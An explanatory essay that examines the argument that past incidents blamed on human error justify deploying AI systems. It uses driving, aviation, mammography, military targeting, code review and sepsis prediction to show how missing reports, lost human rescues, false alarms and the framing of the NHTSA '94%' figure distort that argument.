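# Using records of past incidents to justify deploying AI systems

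## The argument from past human error

An incident record is a collection of reports on accidents, errors or near misses, gathered under some rule about what counts. Examples include police files on car crashes, a hospital's reviews of missed diagnoses, an army's inquiries into civilian deaths and a software company's log of outages. Investigators mostly use such records to find out what went wrong. Over the past decade or so, governments, companies and researchers have also used them to argue for artificial intelligence. They reason that people caused these accidents and a machine would not have, so the machine should do the work or at least help with it.

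Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. People record the incidents that occur in some activity.
2. Investigators put most of those incidents down to human error.
3. The AI system does not make those errors.
4. So the system would have prevented those incidents.
5. So deploying the system will reduce harm.

Hardly anyone states the argument from past human error in full, but one speech came close. In July 2016 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, told a symposium on automated vehicles that 94% of crashes trace back to "a human choice or error". With a way to account for all those choices, the administrator said in NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), the country could potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes. The administrator thus treated the entire human share of crashes, rounded up to 95%, as the share that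 automation might prevent or mitigate, with no deduction for crashes that an automated car would fail to avoid or would cause itself.

The British government made much the same case ten years later. Its press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) says that technology "could cut out human error altogether" and that drivers contribute to 88% of reported collisions. Researchers make the argument too. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), a review of research on roadworks, cites an estimate that human factors contribute to around 82.7% of crashes there. It expects that "driver errors and imperfections will be eliminated" once automation does the driving, though it concedes that malfunctions could reduce the benefit. Waymo, the US driverless taxi company, went beyond citing percentages and tested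 its software in simulations of past fatal crashes, which it described in *Replaying real life* (2021).

UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* (2025) reports that researchers ran AI software on old mammograms from women whose cancers were found after a radiologist had read the scan as normal. They estimated that AI could cut the number of such cancers by 30%. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) used several thousand incidents of civilian harm to identify AI functions that might prevent such harm, then applied the list to a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how the monitoring company Datadog ran an AI reviewer on old code changes that had contributed to incidents, then asked the engineers who owned those incidents whether its comments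 would have made a difference.

These versions differ in how much they claim. Lewis and Ilachinski state that no technology will bring the risk to civilians down to zero, while the roadworks review considers, as an "optimistic estimation", the avoidance of every crash with a driver-related cause. But they share two weaknesses. First, a machine that never gets drunk can still misjudge a gap in traffic. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports that driver error is the final failure in more than nine out of ten crashes, but that only about a third of crashes came from mistakes that automated cars would avoid simply by perceiving better and never being incapacitated. To avoid the rest, somebody would have to program the cars specifically to drive in a way that prevents them. Second, preventing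 old incidents does not necessarily reduce harm overall, because, as *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) puts it, "the elimination of human error does not imply the elimination of machine error."

### The basic terms

Exposure is the amount of activity during which incidents could have happened, such as miles traveled, flights, scans or code changes. A count of incidents means little without it. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company where engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes every day, and a small fraction of these changes cause severe incidents. The low rate of incidents per change suggests that the engineers are fairly good at their jobs, but someone who read only the outage reports, which cover only the bad changes, might conclude that they were careless.

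The human benchmark for an AI system's incident rate is the rate among people doing the same activity under comparable conditions. Making the two rates comparable takes work. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The data on automated cars came from federally required crash reports and the data on human drivers from police reports, so the researchers read the narratives of the automated cars' incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the crash involvements of highly automated vehicles met, or possibly met, that standard. On this basis, Waymo's rate per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate. Without this screening, the researchers would have counted several times too many crashes against the automated cars, so a careless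 comparison can also make an AI system look worse than it is.

The choice of human benchmark also matters. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to measure self-driving cars against "careful and competent" drivers, a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. A car could easily beat that average and still drive worse than a sober person who is paying attention.

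The claim that an AI system would have prevented past incidents is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different, and nobody can observe whether it is true. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) states that counterfactual simulations predict what could have occurred but "cannot definitively predict exactly what would ...", because other people on the road might have behaved differently. The same difficulty arises in medicine, where an AI system's mark on a scan can affect a diagnosis only if a radiologist believes it and acts. Hannah Milch, a radiologist and co-author of the review reported in UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, called finding a cancer retrospectively "very different" from showing that AI in routine screening would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

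In the study of old mammograms, the software had a sensitivity (the share of real problems flagged) of 76% on 148 scans that radiologists had read as normal but that were followed by a cancer diagnosis. The share of misses it would have corrected is probably lower, because some of the cancers were invisible on the mammogram. The software flagged 69% of the scans in that group, but it marked the actual cancer only 22% of the time, and a radiologist who followed up the wrong spot might have found nothing.

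A false alarm is a warning or intervention in a case where nothing was wrong. Sensitivity and false alarms usually rise together, since the easiest way to catch more problems is to flag more cases. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows this tradeoff in Norwegian data. Flagging the 3% of examinations with the highest scores catches 81.5% of the cancers detected at screening, and flagging the top 10% catches 93%. In a million examinations, moving from 3% to 10% adds roughly 70,000 flags, most of them on healthy women. The top 10% contained only 38% of the cancers that surfaced between screenings, which include the ones radiologists missed.

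An incident record contains only cases where something went wrong, so a test on the record alone can measure sensitivity but cannot reveal false alarms. The technology company with tens of thousands of daily code changes used to ban all of them during busy periods such as the holiday season. Tested against past incidents from those periods, the ban would score perfectly, because it would have stopped every outage that a code change caused. But the company has moved away from it because engineers could not release their work.

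### What the conclusion needs

That deploying a system will reduce harm is a claim about a balance. The sum behind it has four parts:

*net benefit = harm prevented − harm from lost human rescues − harm from false alarms − harm from new failures*

A human rescue is a case in which a person stopped a problem before it became an incident, such as a driver braking because a ball has rolled into the road or a nurse questioning a dose. If an AI system takes that person's place and does not step in, an incident occurs that the person would have prevented.

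A false alarm can waste a minute or kill someone. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case that may have been a deadly false alarm. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing images and video, detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and took off the arm of a third, who says that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, so it remains in dispute whether the vehicle was a threat. An evaluation that scored the software only on finding vehicles that people overlook would count this detection as a success either way.

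New failures are harms that the system causes and that rarely or never appear in the record of human incidents. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes what happened when a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco. Some of Waymo's cars requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing, the requests came in faster than the staff could clear them, and several cars got stuck together at the same intersections. Police records on human drivers would not have led anyone to look for this problem.

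Incident records can help estimate only the harm that an AI system would have prevented. They omit cases where people averted an incident, and they cannot include false alarms or new kinds of failure from a system that was not yet running. Everything the formula subtracts must therefore be estimated from other evidence.

These ideas are already familiar in road safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes an established criterion, "positive risk balance", which a self-driving car meets if it is safer than a human-driven one. People usually state it in terms of fatality rates. The paper recommends also counting injuries, and using rates for the places and conditions where the car will drive instead of a national average. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise aims for roads that are safer overall with automated vehicles than they "would otherwise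 be".

The formula measures harm, and a count of incidents is only a proxy for that. In the 2016 speech, the head of NHTSA asked whether it is a crash or a life saved when an automated car brakes hard for a child and the car behind taps its bumper. A tally of crashes would count it as a harm.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They describe no real system, and they treat every incident as equally harmful.

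Suppose that people carry out a million operations of some kind, and 100 incidents result. Human error caused 80 of them. The other 20 came from 400 hazards with other causes, such as broken equipment, bad weather or somebody else's mistake. People kept the remaining 380 hazards from becoming incidents, a success rate of 95%, but the incident record does not include them.

A developer proposes a system that replaces the people entirely. Engineers replay the 100 incidents through it and find that it would have avoided 60 of the 80 that began with human error. It would have done no better than people did on the other 20, which did not begin with human error. They therefore forecast that incidents will fall from 100 to 40.

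Once deployed, the system faces all 400 hazards, including the 380 that people used to handle. It handles 85% of them, or 340, and the other 60 become incidents. The 20 errors it does not avoid bring the total to 80. If it also introduces 30 new failures, the total is 110, and the activity is more dangerous than before.

| Source of incidents | People | Replay forecast | System in use | System in use, with new failures |
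|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the kind people make | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hazards that nobody and nothing stopped | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| New failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 80 | 110 |

The system prevents 60 incidents but loses 40 rescues and adds 30 new failures, so the formula gives a net benefit of minus 10. This calculation assumes no false alarms, which is generous to the system.

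The replay was accurate, and the system does avoid those 60 errors. It still does worse overall because it handles 85% of the 400 hazards, down from 95%, which adds 40 incidents. With the 30 new failures included, the system would have to handle 87.5% of the hazards to match the people it replaced.

Different numbers could have favoured the system. Suppose there had been only 40 hazards, of which people rescued 20. The record would still contain 100 incidents, 80 begun by human error and 20 not, and the replay would still forecast 40. But a system that lost all 20 rescues would now have 60 incidents, or 90 with the new failures, so deploying it would be an improvement. The same record and replay are therefore consistent with a system that reduces incidents and with one that increases them, depending on how often people had been stepping in.

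The points above apply to a system that replaces people. If a system only advises people, they can still make rescues, so fewer are lost. Some may still be lost, because people who rely on a tool may watch less closely. An advisory system also prevents fewer incidents, because people have to act on its advice. In the invented example, if people acted on the system's warnings in 30 of the 60 cases and still made all 380 rescues, incidents would fall to 70, before counting any new failures. That is worse than the replay forecast but better than the result of replacement.

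Much of the evidence from past incidents in war and software concerns AI that advises people. In a 2023 summary, CNA, the research organisation where Lewis and Ilachinski did their study, sorted more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm into 12 pathways and judged that AI could at least partly mitigate each pathway. Most of the functions it proposed would alert people, for example that someone has walked into the target area or that the vehicle in view is no longer the one they were following. Datadog's AI reviewer writes comments for engineers, who can ignore them.

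Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* how, as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He writes that the outcome might have been different with AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but he still thinks it would be a mistake to let a machine make the decision. His error is the kind of incident that step 2 of the argument collects, and he takes it as a reason to give the platoon leader better information and leave him in charge. The driving version of the argument usually aims to remove the driver, which also removes any rescues the driver used to make.

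## What a record of failures leaves out

The invented example included all 100 incidents that occurred. No real record is that complete, because some incidents go unreported. The missing reports make people look safer than they are, which weakens the case for an AI system. But records also leave out rescues and ordinary cases, which makes the system look better than it is.

### Incidents that nobody reported

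Whether a minor crash enters US police records depends partly on where it happens. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists each state's threshold for reporting a crash without injuries. The minimum damage is $300 in Arizona and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while in Pennsylvania a crash is reportable if a vehicle needs towing. If a driver calls the police about a crash below the threshold, the officers may not file a report, and many drivers never call.

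Blincoe and colleagues estimate that the police recorded fewer than half of the crashes in the United States in 2019.

| Type of crash | In police records | Not in police records | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4.39 million | 6.50 million | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2.22 million | 1.04 million | 31.9% |
| Fatal | 33,621 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 6.65 million | 7.55 million | 53.2% |

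The share of injured people missing from the records falls as injuries get worse. It is 34% for minor injuries, 6% for serious ones, and an estimated zero for the two most severe grades that people survive.

These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. They rely on a survey from late 2009 and early 2010, in which interviewers spoke to about 2,300 households that had been in a crash in the previous year. The answers implied that the police never learned of about 36% of the vehicles damaged in crashes that left their occupants unhurt. Insurers had many more claims than the survey could account for. The researchers relied on the claims, and their final estimate is about 60%. They then applied the rates from around 2010 to crashes in 2019, so the table depends on the assumption that drivers' reporting habits had not changed in a decade.

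Even so, under-reporting to the police clearly biases the comparison against driverless cars. If a driverless car crashed exactly as often as people do and its operator reported every contact, a comparison with police records would make it appear to crash 2.1 times as often as people, or 1.5 times as often if only injury crashes count. This is why Teoh and colleagues had to screen the reports on automated cars before comparing them with police data. Under-reporting also shrinks the estimated benefit, because a forecast based on police files leaves out a million injury crashes a year, some of which the car might have prevented.

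The effect of under-reporting on the percentages of crashes blamed on human error is harder to determine. The missing crashes are mostly minor, and nobody investigated them. Fatal crashes make up 0.5% of the police record but about 0.24% of all crashes, so the record over-represents serious crashes. Minor crashes, such as scraped bumpers in car parks, may have different causes from serious ones, such as cars leaving the road at night.

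Records can also miss mistakes because people have little reason to report their own if they expect punishment. *A Review of Selected Aviation Human Factors Taxonomies* describes two American schemes that offer pilots limited immunity from prosecution if they report their own errors. NASA runs one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and individual airlines run the other, the Aviation Safety Action Program. NASA's system received almost 2,000 reports a week in 2019.

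Even that many reports can give a distorted picture. PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots that studied cockpit automation for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed 734 of them in detail. Almost 60% involved an aircraft that had strayed sideways off its route. The monthly count of those reports peaked around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth were introducing new departure routes that crews had trouble flying. Officials withdrew the routes to fix the problems, and the reports declined at about the same time. A developer who saw the 60% figure without the dates might have concluded that pilots most needed help staying on course.

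Changes in how an agency counts can mislead in the same way. From samples of police reports, NHTSA estimated 2.25 million injuries in 2010 and 2.74 million in 2019. Blincoe and colleagues attribute the increase to a more accurate sampling system that NHTSA adopted in 2016, and think the true number was roughly stable. If a carmaker had launched a crash-avoidance system across its fleet in 2015, a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted against the system because of the change in sampling.

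The bias reverses if the AI system's own incidents go unrecorded. For example, a hospital might have a well-used form for staff medication errors but none for a software score that misled a doctor. In US driving, though, under-reporting mostly makes automated vehicles look worse compared with human drivers.

### Accidents that people prevented

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied where to add armour to Allied bombers. He recommended armouring the places where returning planes had no bullet holes, rather than those where the holes clustered, because planes hit in the unmarked places had not come back. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) retells the story as a warning about aviation data. Wald could examine only the planes that survived, whereas accident investigators examine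 the flights that failed and see almost nothing of the flights that nearly failed.

Statisticians call it selection on the outcome when researchers choose cases by how they ended and then draw conclusions about what led to the ending. Researchers who study only accidents can say what share of them involved human error, but not how often human error leads to an accident. That rate can be tiny even when the share is large.

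Aviation has numbers for this. According to Holbrook and colleagues, analyses of accident data implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents. In a talk to pilots, Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, set that percentage beside ten years of worldwide jet traffic, from 2007 to 2016. There were 244 million departures and 388 accidents, of which 80% is 310. Suppose, purely for illustration, that pilots made some error on half of all flights. Then

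*P(accident | error) = P(error | accident) × P(accident) ÷ P(error)*

*= 0.8 × (388 ÷ 244,000,000) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.0000025*

or about one accident for every 390,000 flights with an error. If pilots had been ten times worse and had caused ten times as many accidents, but mechanical and other failures had also grown tenfold, the share due to human error would still have been 80%.

People have used the 80% figure to argue for removing pilots. In its 2016 plans for air taxis, Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as soon as possible because it would be safest. Holbrook and colleagues object that this assumes pilots make flying less safe overall. They argue that a safety estimate for an autonomous aircraft is incomplete until someone knows what the pilots were contributing.

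To learn what a record of failures leaves out, somebody has to watch flights on which nothing goes wrong. Airlines do this in Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in on ordinary flights and note threats, crew errors and how the crew deals with both. The PARC/CAST group obtained data from 9,155 such flights around the world. Aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of them, and bad weather did on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed the plan that the crew had originally entered into the flight computer. The group's first finding was that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system depends on them to do so.

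Some of the malfunctions came from the automation itself. On a Malaysian Boeing 777 flying near Perth in 2005, a software fault let the autopilot and the main flight computer use readings from a sensor that the aircraft had already identified as faulty. The aircraft's documentation contained no specific instructions for what followed. PARC/CAST lists the flight among several cases in which pilots had to rely on their own knowledge and skill because no checklist covered the situation.

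The group also looked at 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, meaning events that a formal board investigated but that fell short of an accident. Malfunctions occurred in more than half of the major incidents but only 15% of the accidents. We would expect this pattern if crews are good at containing malfunctions, because more of the events involving malfunctions would then end as incidents rather than accidents. However, this is only weak evidence, because the samples are small and the group chose only events connected with managing the aircraft's flight path.

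Holbrook combined the audit figure with the traffic data. If crews managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights that did not end in an accident, they did so on 48.8 million flights in ten years, or about 157,000 for every accident attributed to human error.

Most of those malfunctions would probably not have brought the aircraft down even if the crew had done nothing, so Holbrook's figure is not a count of averted accidents. The 80% is also the top of a range that starts at 70%. But the figures show how good a replacement would have to be. A pilotless system that avoided all 310 accidents attributed to people would lose the entire gain if it let one in 157,000 of the malfunctions become an accident. If only one malfunction in a thousand was dangerous, the system would have to handle all but one in 157 of the dangerous ones to keep the number of accidents the same. An engineer might well think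 that achievable, but nobody could confirm it from accident reports, because they leave out the 48.8 million flights.

Not every rescue should count against an AI system, either. PARC/CAST includes errors by pilots and other people among the risks that pilots reduce. For example, a second pilot may catch a wrong altitude that the first typed in, but that rescue would be unnecessary if no pilot were entering altitudes. A fair comparison would count only the rescues that would still be needed without people, such as those involving broken equipment or thunderstorms.

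Pilots also don't always step in well. In the audit data, crews abandoned only 3% of unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is not properly set up for landing. When they did abandon one, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, 98% of the time. Still, 87% of unstabilised approaches ended in a landing within all the limits, which could reflect either skill or forgiving limits. More than 60% of the 26 accidents involved a mistake in flying the aircraft by hand. The case for counting rescues requires only that rescues greatly outnumber accidents, not that pilots be excellent.

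Written procedures do not supply the missing information either. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, which found that only 12.4% fully kept to the heights and tracks of the published arrival routes. Nobody knows how many of the deviations were sensible, such as a detour around a storm, and how many were sloppy. An automated pilot built to follow the published routes exactly would fly differently from almost nine crews in ten, and accident reports would not reveal whether the difference mattered. Holbrook and Null (2023) add in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that designers who try to protect a system from its operators can end up removing the operators' ability to intervene.

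A famous rescue took place on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at a command centre outside Moscow and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The warning system was also new, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

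Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, because other officials would still have had to decide how to respond. But since no one launched missiles, that night would not appear in any collection of military disasters. Someone who studied only the disasters would find many officers who misjudged a situation, and no reason to keep an officer whose job included doubting the computer.

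### Cases where nothing was wrong

A test on past incidents cannot reveal false alarms, as the holiday ban on code changes showed. Another invented example shows how much false alarms can reduce the value of a warning.

Suppose a software company makes 100,000 code changes in a year, and 50 of them cause incidents. It runs an AI reviewer on those 50, and the reviewer flags 11. The managers are pleased, because human reviewers had approved all 50, and the tool would have given the company a chance to stop 22% of its incidents. But they have not measured how often the tool flags harmless changes. Suppose it flags 5% of them.

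| Code changes | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause an incident | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Harmless | 4,998 | 94,952 | 99,950 |
| Total | 5,009 | 94,991 | 100,000 |

Engineers would receive 5,009 warnings, of which 11, or one in 455, would point to a real problem. The test on past incidents covered only the top row of the table.

In general, if *p* is the share of cases with a real problem, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, then

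*share of warnings that are right = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))*

When *p* is very small, *f* matters more than most people expect. Raising the sensitivity from 22% to 100%, so that all 50 bad changes are flagged, would improve the ratio only to about one in 101. Leaving the sensitivity at 22% and cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would improve it to about one in 46. So the company would get more useful warnings per flag by reducing the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated from its incident record.

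One useful warning in 455 may still be worth having, but managers need the whole table to decide. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each flag, the company would spend about 835 hours a year, or 76 hours for each incident the reviewer caught. That time is well spent if an incident shuts down a bank's payments for a day, but not if the usual incident is a broken page that somebody can restore in five minutes.

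Hospitals have faced a version of this problem. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, built a widely adopted model that scores inpatients for their risk of developing sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations, with and without sepsis, so they could measure false alarms as well as missed cases.

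Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, and caught 843. It generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, and 6,128 of these did not involve sepsis. About one flagged hospitalization in eight was a real case.

The value to patients was smaller still, because doctors and nurses were already treating many of the patients the model flagged. Wong and colleagues found that it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. By that measure, the model was useful in about one in 38 of the hospitalizations it flagged. A test on sepsis cases alone would have shown that the model caught a third of them, but not that it also raised 6,128 false alarms. And if the researchers had not checked who was already receiving treatment, they might have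 credited the model with all 843 cases.

Part of the dispute with Epic was over what counted as an incident. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Hospitals enter these codes to get paid, so billing rules and incentives affect what is recorded.

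Later results varied widely. A common measure of such a model's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of the original model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a hospital could not have relied on another hospital's result.

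The 2021 findings are out of date as an assessment of the product, because Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, while the second learns from each hospital's data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 inpatient encounters in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a big improvement. But it also found that few of the alerts were correct, that staff faced a heavy load of them, and that performance differed considerably between institutions.

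A model can score well in evaluations and still produce mostly false alerts, because most inpatients do not have sepsis. If 50 of 1,000 inpatients develop it, a capable model that flags 40 of them and 15% of the other patients will flag about 183 people, about 143 of them wrongly. The alert load on a ward may be heavier than these figures suggest. Many evaluations count each patient once, using the patient's highest score, but the model keeps producing new scores throughout the stay. A patient without sepsis whose score hovers around the threshold for three days can set off many alerts and still count as a single false alarm.

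### Filling the gaps

To estimate an incident rate from an incomplete record, researchers need to know the exposure, such as miles driven or changes made, and how many incidents the record misses. Surveys and insurance claims can provide an estimate of the missing incidents, and Waymo corrects its human benchmarks for under-reporting in this way. Researchers can instead compare only outcomes that are nearly always recorded, such as deaths and the most serious injuries. This avoids the correction but discards most of the data, since only about one in 420 US crashes is fatal.

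Rescues are harder to collect, partly because the people who perform them see no reason to report them. Pilots and air traffic controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that adapting to routine disturbances was simply part of the job. Observers can record rescues instead. Air traffic organisations in Britain and Ireland run a survey in which observers record what controllers do to keep a situation from turning bad, such as how they scan their displays and listen to pilots. Line Operations Safety Audits also count rescues, but they start from threats and errors, and Holbrook and colleagues point out that operators often act before any threat has appeared.

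Existing incident reports also contain rescues that nobody has counted. In one report that Holbrook analysed, an Airbus crew were discussing a possible runway change when their aircraft began to sink below its assigned height and stopped responding to the autopilot's control panel. They stopped the descent about 400 feet too low. Holbrook noted distraction and high workload, which a search for errors would also find. But the crew had also briefed each other on what to expect. When a controller gave them a telephone number to ring, they put off the call to concentrate on the aircraft, and they landed without trouble. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Matthews, 2025) describes NASA work that uses large language models to find such behaviour in the reports, which would be slow work for human readers. This method will still miss the best rescues, which happen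 so early that there is nothing to report.

Flight recorders may capture some of the problems that crews correct in time. Holbrook describes an analysis of 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet. An algorithm learned which patterns in the data tended to precede the excess speed, and the researchers then searched the other 500 flights for the same patterns. They found crews who had been heading for the same problem and had corrected it in time, for instance by slowing the descent. Flights like these would be a valuable test for an automated pilot. Developers could put the system in the same situation a minute before the crew's correction and see whether it also corrects the problem.

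The false-alarm rate is the easiest missing figure to estimate, because ordinary cases are plentiful. The software company could add 1,000 harmless changes, picked at random, to the 50 that caused incidents. The reviewer would flag about 50 of the harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Across all 99,950 harmless changes, that rate produces about 5,000 false alarms, so only 0.2% of warnings are right. Dividing the 11 correct flags by the 61 flags in the test would give 18%, which is far too high because one in 21 changes in the test is bad, compared with one in 2,000 in normal use.

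The company could instead match each bad change with harmless ones of the same size, from the same team and in the same part of the code. This tests whether the reviewer can tell a dangerous change from a safe one that resembles it. A reviewer that flagged every large change might do well against a random sample, because bad changes are often large, but it would do no better than chance against changes of equal size. But matched changes look riskier than typical ones, so the reviewer will probably flag a larger share of them than of the changes it sees in daily use. The company still needs the random sample to predict how many warnings its engineers will get.

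## How an incident comes to be labelled human error

Even a complete record would not show what each incident was due to. Somebody has to decide that, and step 2 of the argument from past human error depends on how they decide. The best-known result is the 94% figure that the head of NHTSA cited in 2016. Researchers got it by applying a particular rule to several thousand crashes, and much of the figure results from that rule.

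### From survey to slogan

In 2005 the US Congress authorised NHTSA to study what happens just before crashes, largely to help engineers develop crash-avoidance technology. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes how researchers monitored police and ambulance radio, hurried to the scene, and interviewed drivers and witnesses before the police cleared the wreckage. A crash qualified only if, among other things, an ambulance had been sent and at least one car or other light passenger vehicle needed a tow. NHTSA based its estimates on 5,471 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

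The researchers treated each crash as a simple chain of events. They identified the critical event, the one that made the crash unavoidable, such as a car crossing the centre line. Then they picked the critical reason, the immediate reason for that event, such as the driver falling asleep. They normally picked only one per crash and listed anything else they noticed, such as rain or a worn tyre, as associated factors. NHTSA acknowledges that the choice can be "subjective in nature" and that the critical reason may not be the cause of the crash.

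A case in NHTSA's report shows the effect of this rule. A woman in a pickup truck was overtaking a minivan in the rain, on a curving highway that narrowed from four lanes to three. She felt the rear of the truck slip, lost control, and hit a concrete wall and then the minivan. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre. NHTSA presents the case as an example of a vehicle deficiency, yet the researchers coded the critical reason as a driver decision error, "too fast for conditions", and listed the tyres as an associated factor. They did not always assign the critical reason to the driver, though. When another woman drove past a stop sign that leaves and branches completely covered, they assigned it to the sign.

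NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) assigns the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and lists it as unknown in the remaining 2%. The figure for vehicles is probably too low, because nobody inspected them in detail and the researchers could mostly cite only what they saw from outside. Road design was the critical reason in an estimated 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. The number is so small because a badly designed junction may contribute to crashes for decades but is rarely the last thing to go wrong before a crash.

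The 2015 fact sheet repeats that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, recalls in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that several NHTSA officials told him they deliberately avoided any reference to causation.

Their colleagues described the survey less carefully. According to Vice, NHTSA's web page on automated vehicles attributed the cars' potential to save lives to "one critical and tragic fact", namely that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". Even "serious" was an exaggeration, since about 48% of the drivers in the survey's crashes were unhurt. The news site Streetsblog reported that the transport secretary, Elaine Chao, made the same claim about "accidents" in general on a business channel in January 2018. A Maine resident submitted NHTSA's fact sheet to the state legislature as part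 of an argument against vehicle safety inspections. The survey gave little support to that argument, because its researchers had done little to inspect the vehicles.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents independently of NHTSA. On 18 January 2022 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Associated Press that the transport department should stop using the figure. "It's dangerous," she said in the story, which Transport Topics ran as *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. She argued that it relieved everyone except drivers, including the department itself, of responsibility. NHTSA removed the figure within days. Later that month Homendy told Streetsblog, in *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), that companies developing automated vehicles had been using it to claim that "Our car will just fix it".

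Vice went further and overstated the case by calling the statistic "made up" and claiming there is no good evidence that human error causes most crashes. Smith lists older research, including a 1979 US study that did investigate why crashes happened and found human error to be a definite or probable cause of 90–93% of them. Homendy did not offer a better figure.

The main problem is the phrase "due to", which suggests that a crash has one cause. If better tyres, dry weather or a lower speed would each have kept the pickup on the road, then the crash was due to the tyres, the weather and the speed. If every crash were counted that way, the shares for drivers, vehicles and roads could add up to well over 100%. The survey allowed only one critical reason per crash, so its shares had to add up to 100%, and the 94% assigned to drivers left only 6% for everything else.

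### Sorting the same crashes again

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of IIHS later re-examined the survey's files to find out which of the crashes automated cars would avoid. They considered all the driver-related factors in each crash instead of a single critical reason, and sorted those factors into five groups.

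| Driver-related factor | Example | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other factor | Not noticing a hazard | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Being drunk or asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for the conditions | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Overcorrecting in a skid | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap in traffic | 17% |

The last three groups overlap because a driver can make several mistakes in one crash. The first two add up to 33%, the share of crashes that IIHS expected better perception and constant alertness alone to prevent. Mueller and colleagues assumed for that estimate that every car drives itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but takes the same risks as people do.

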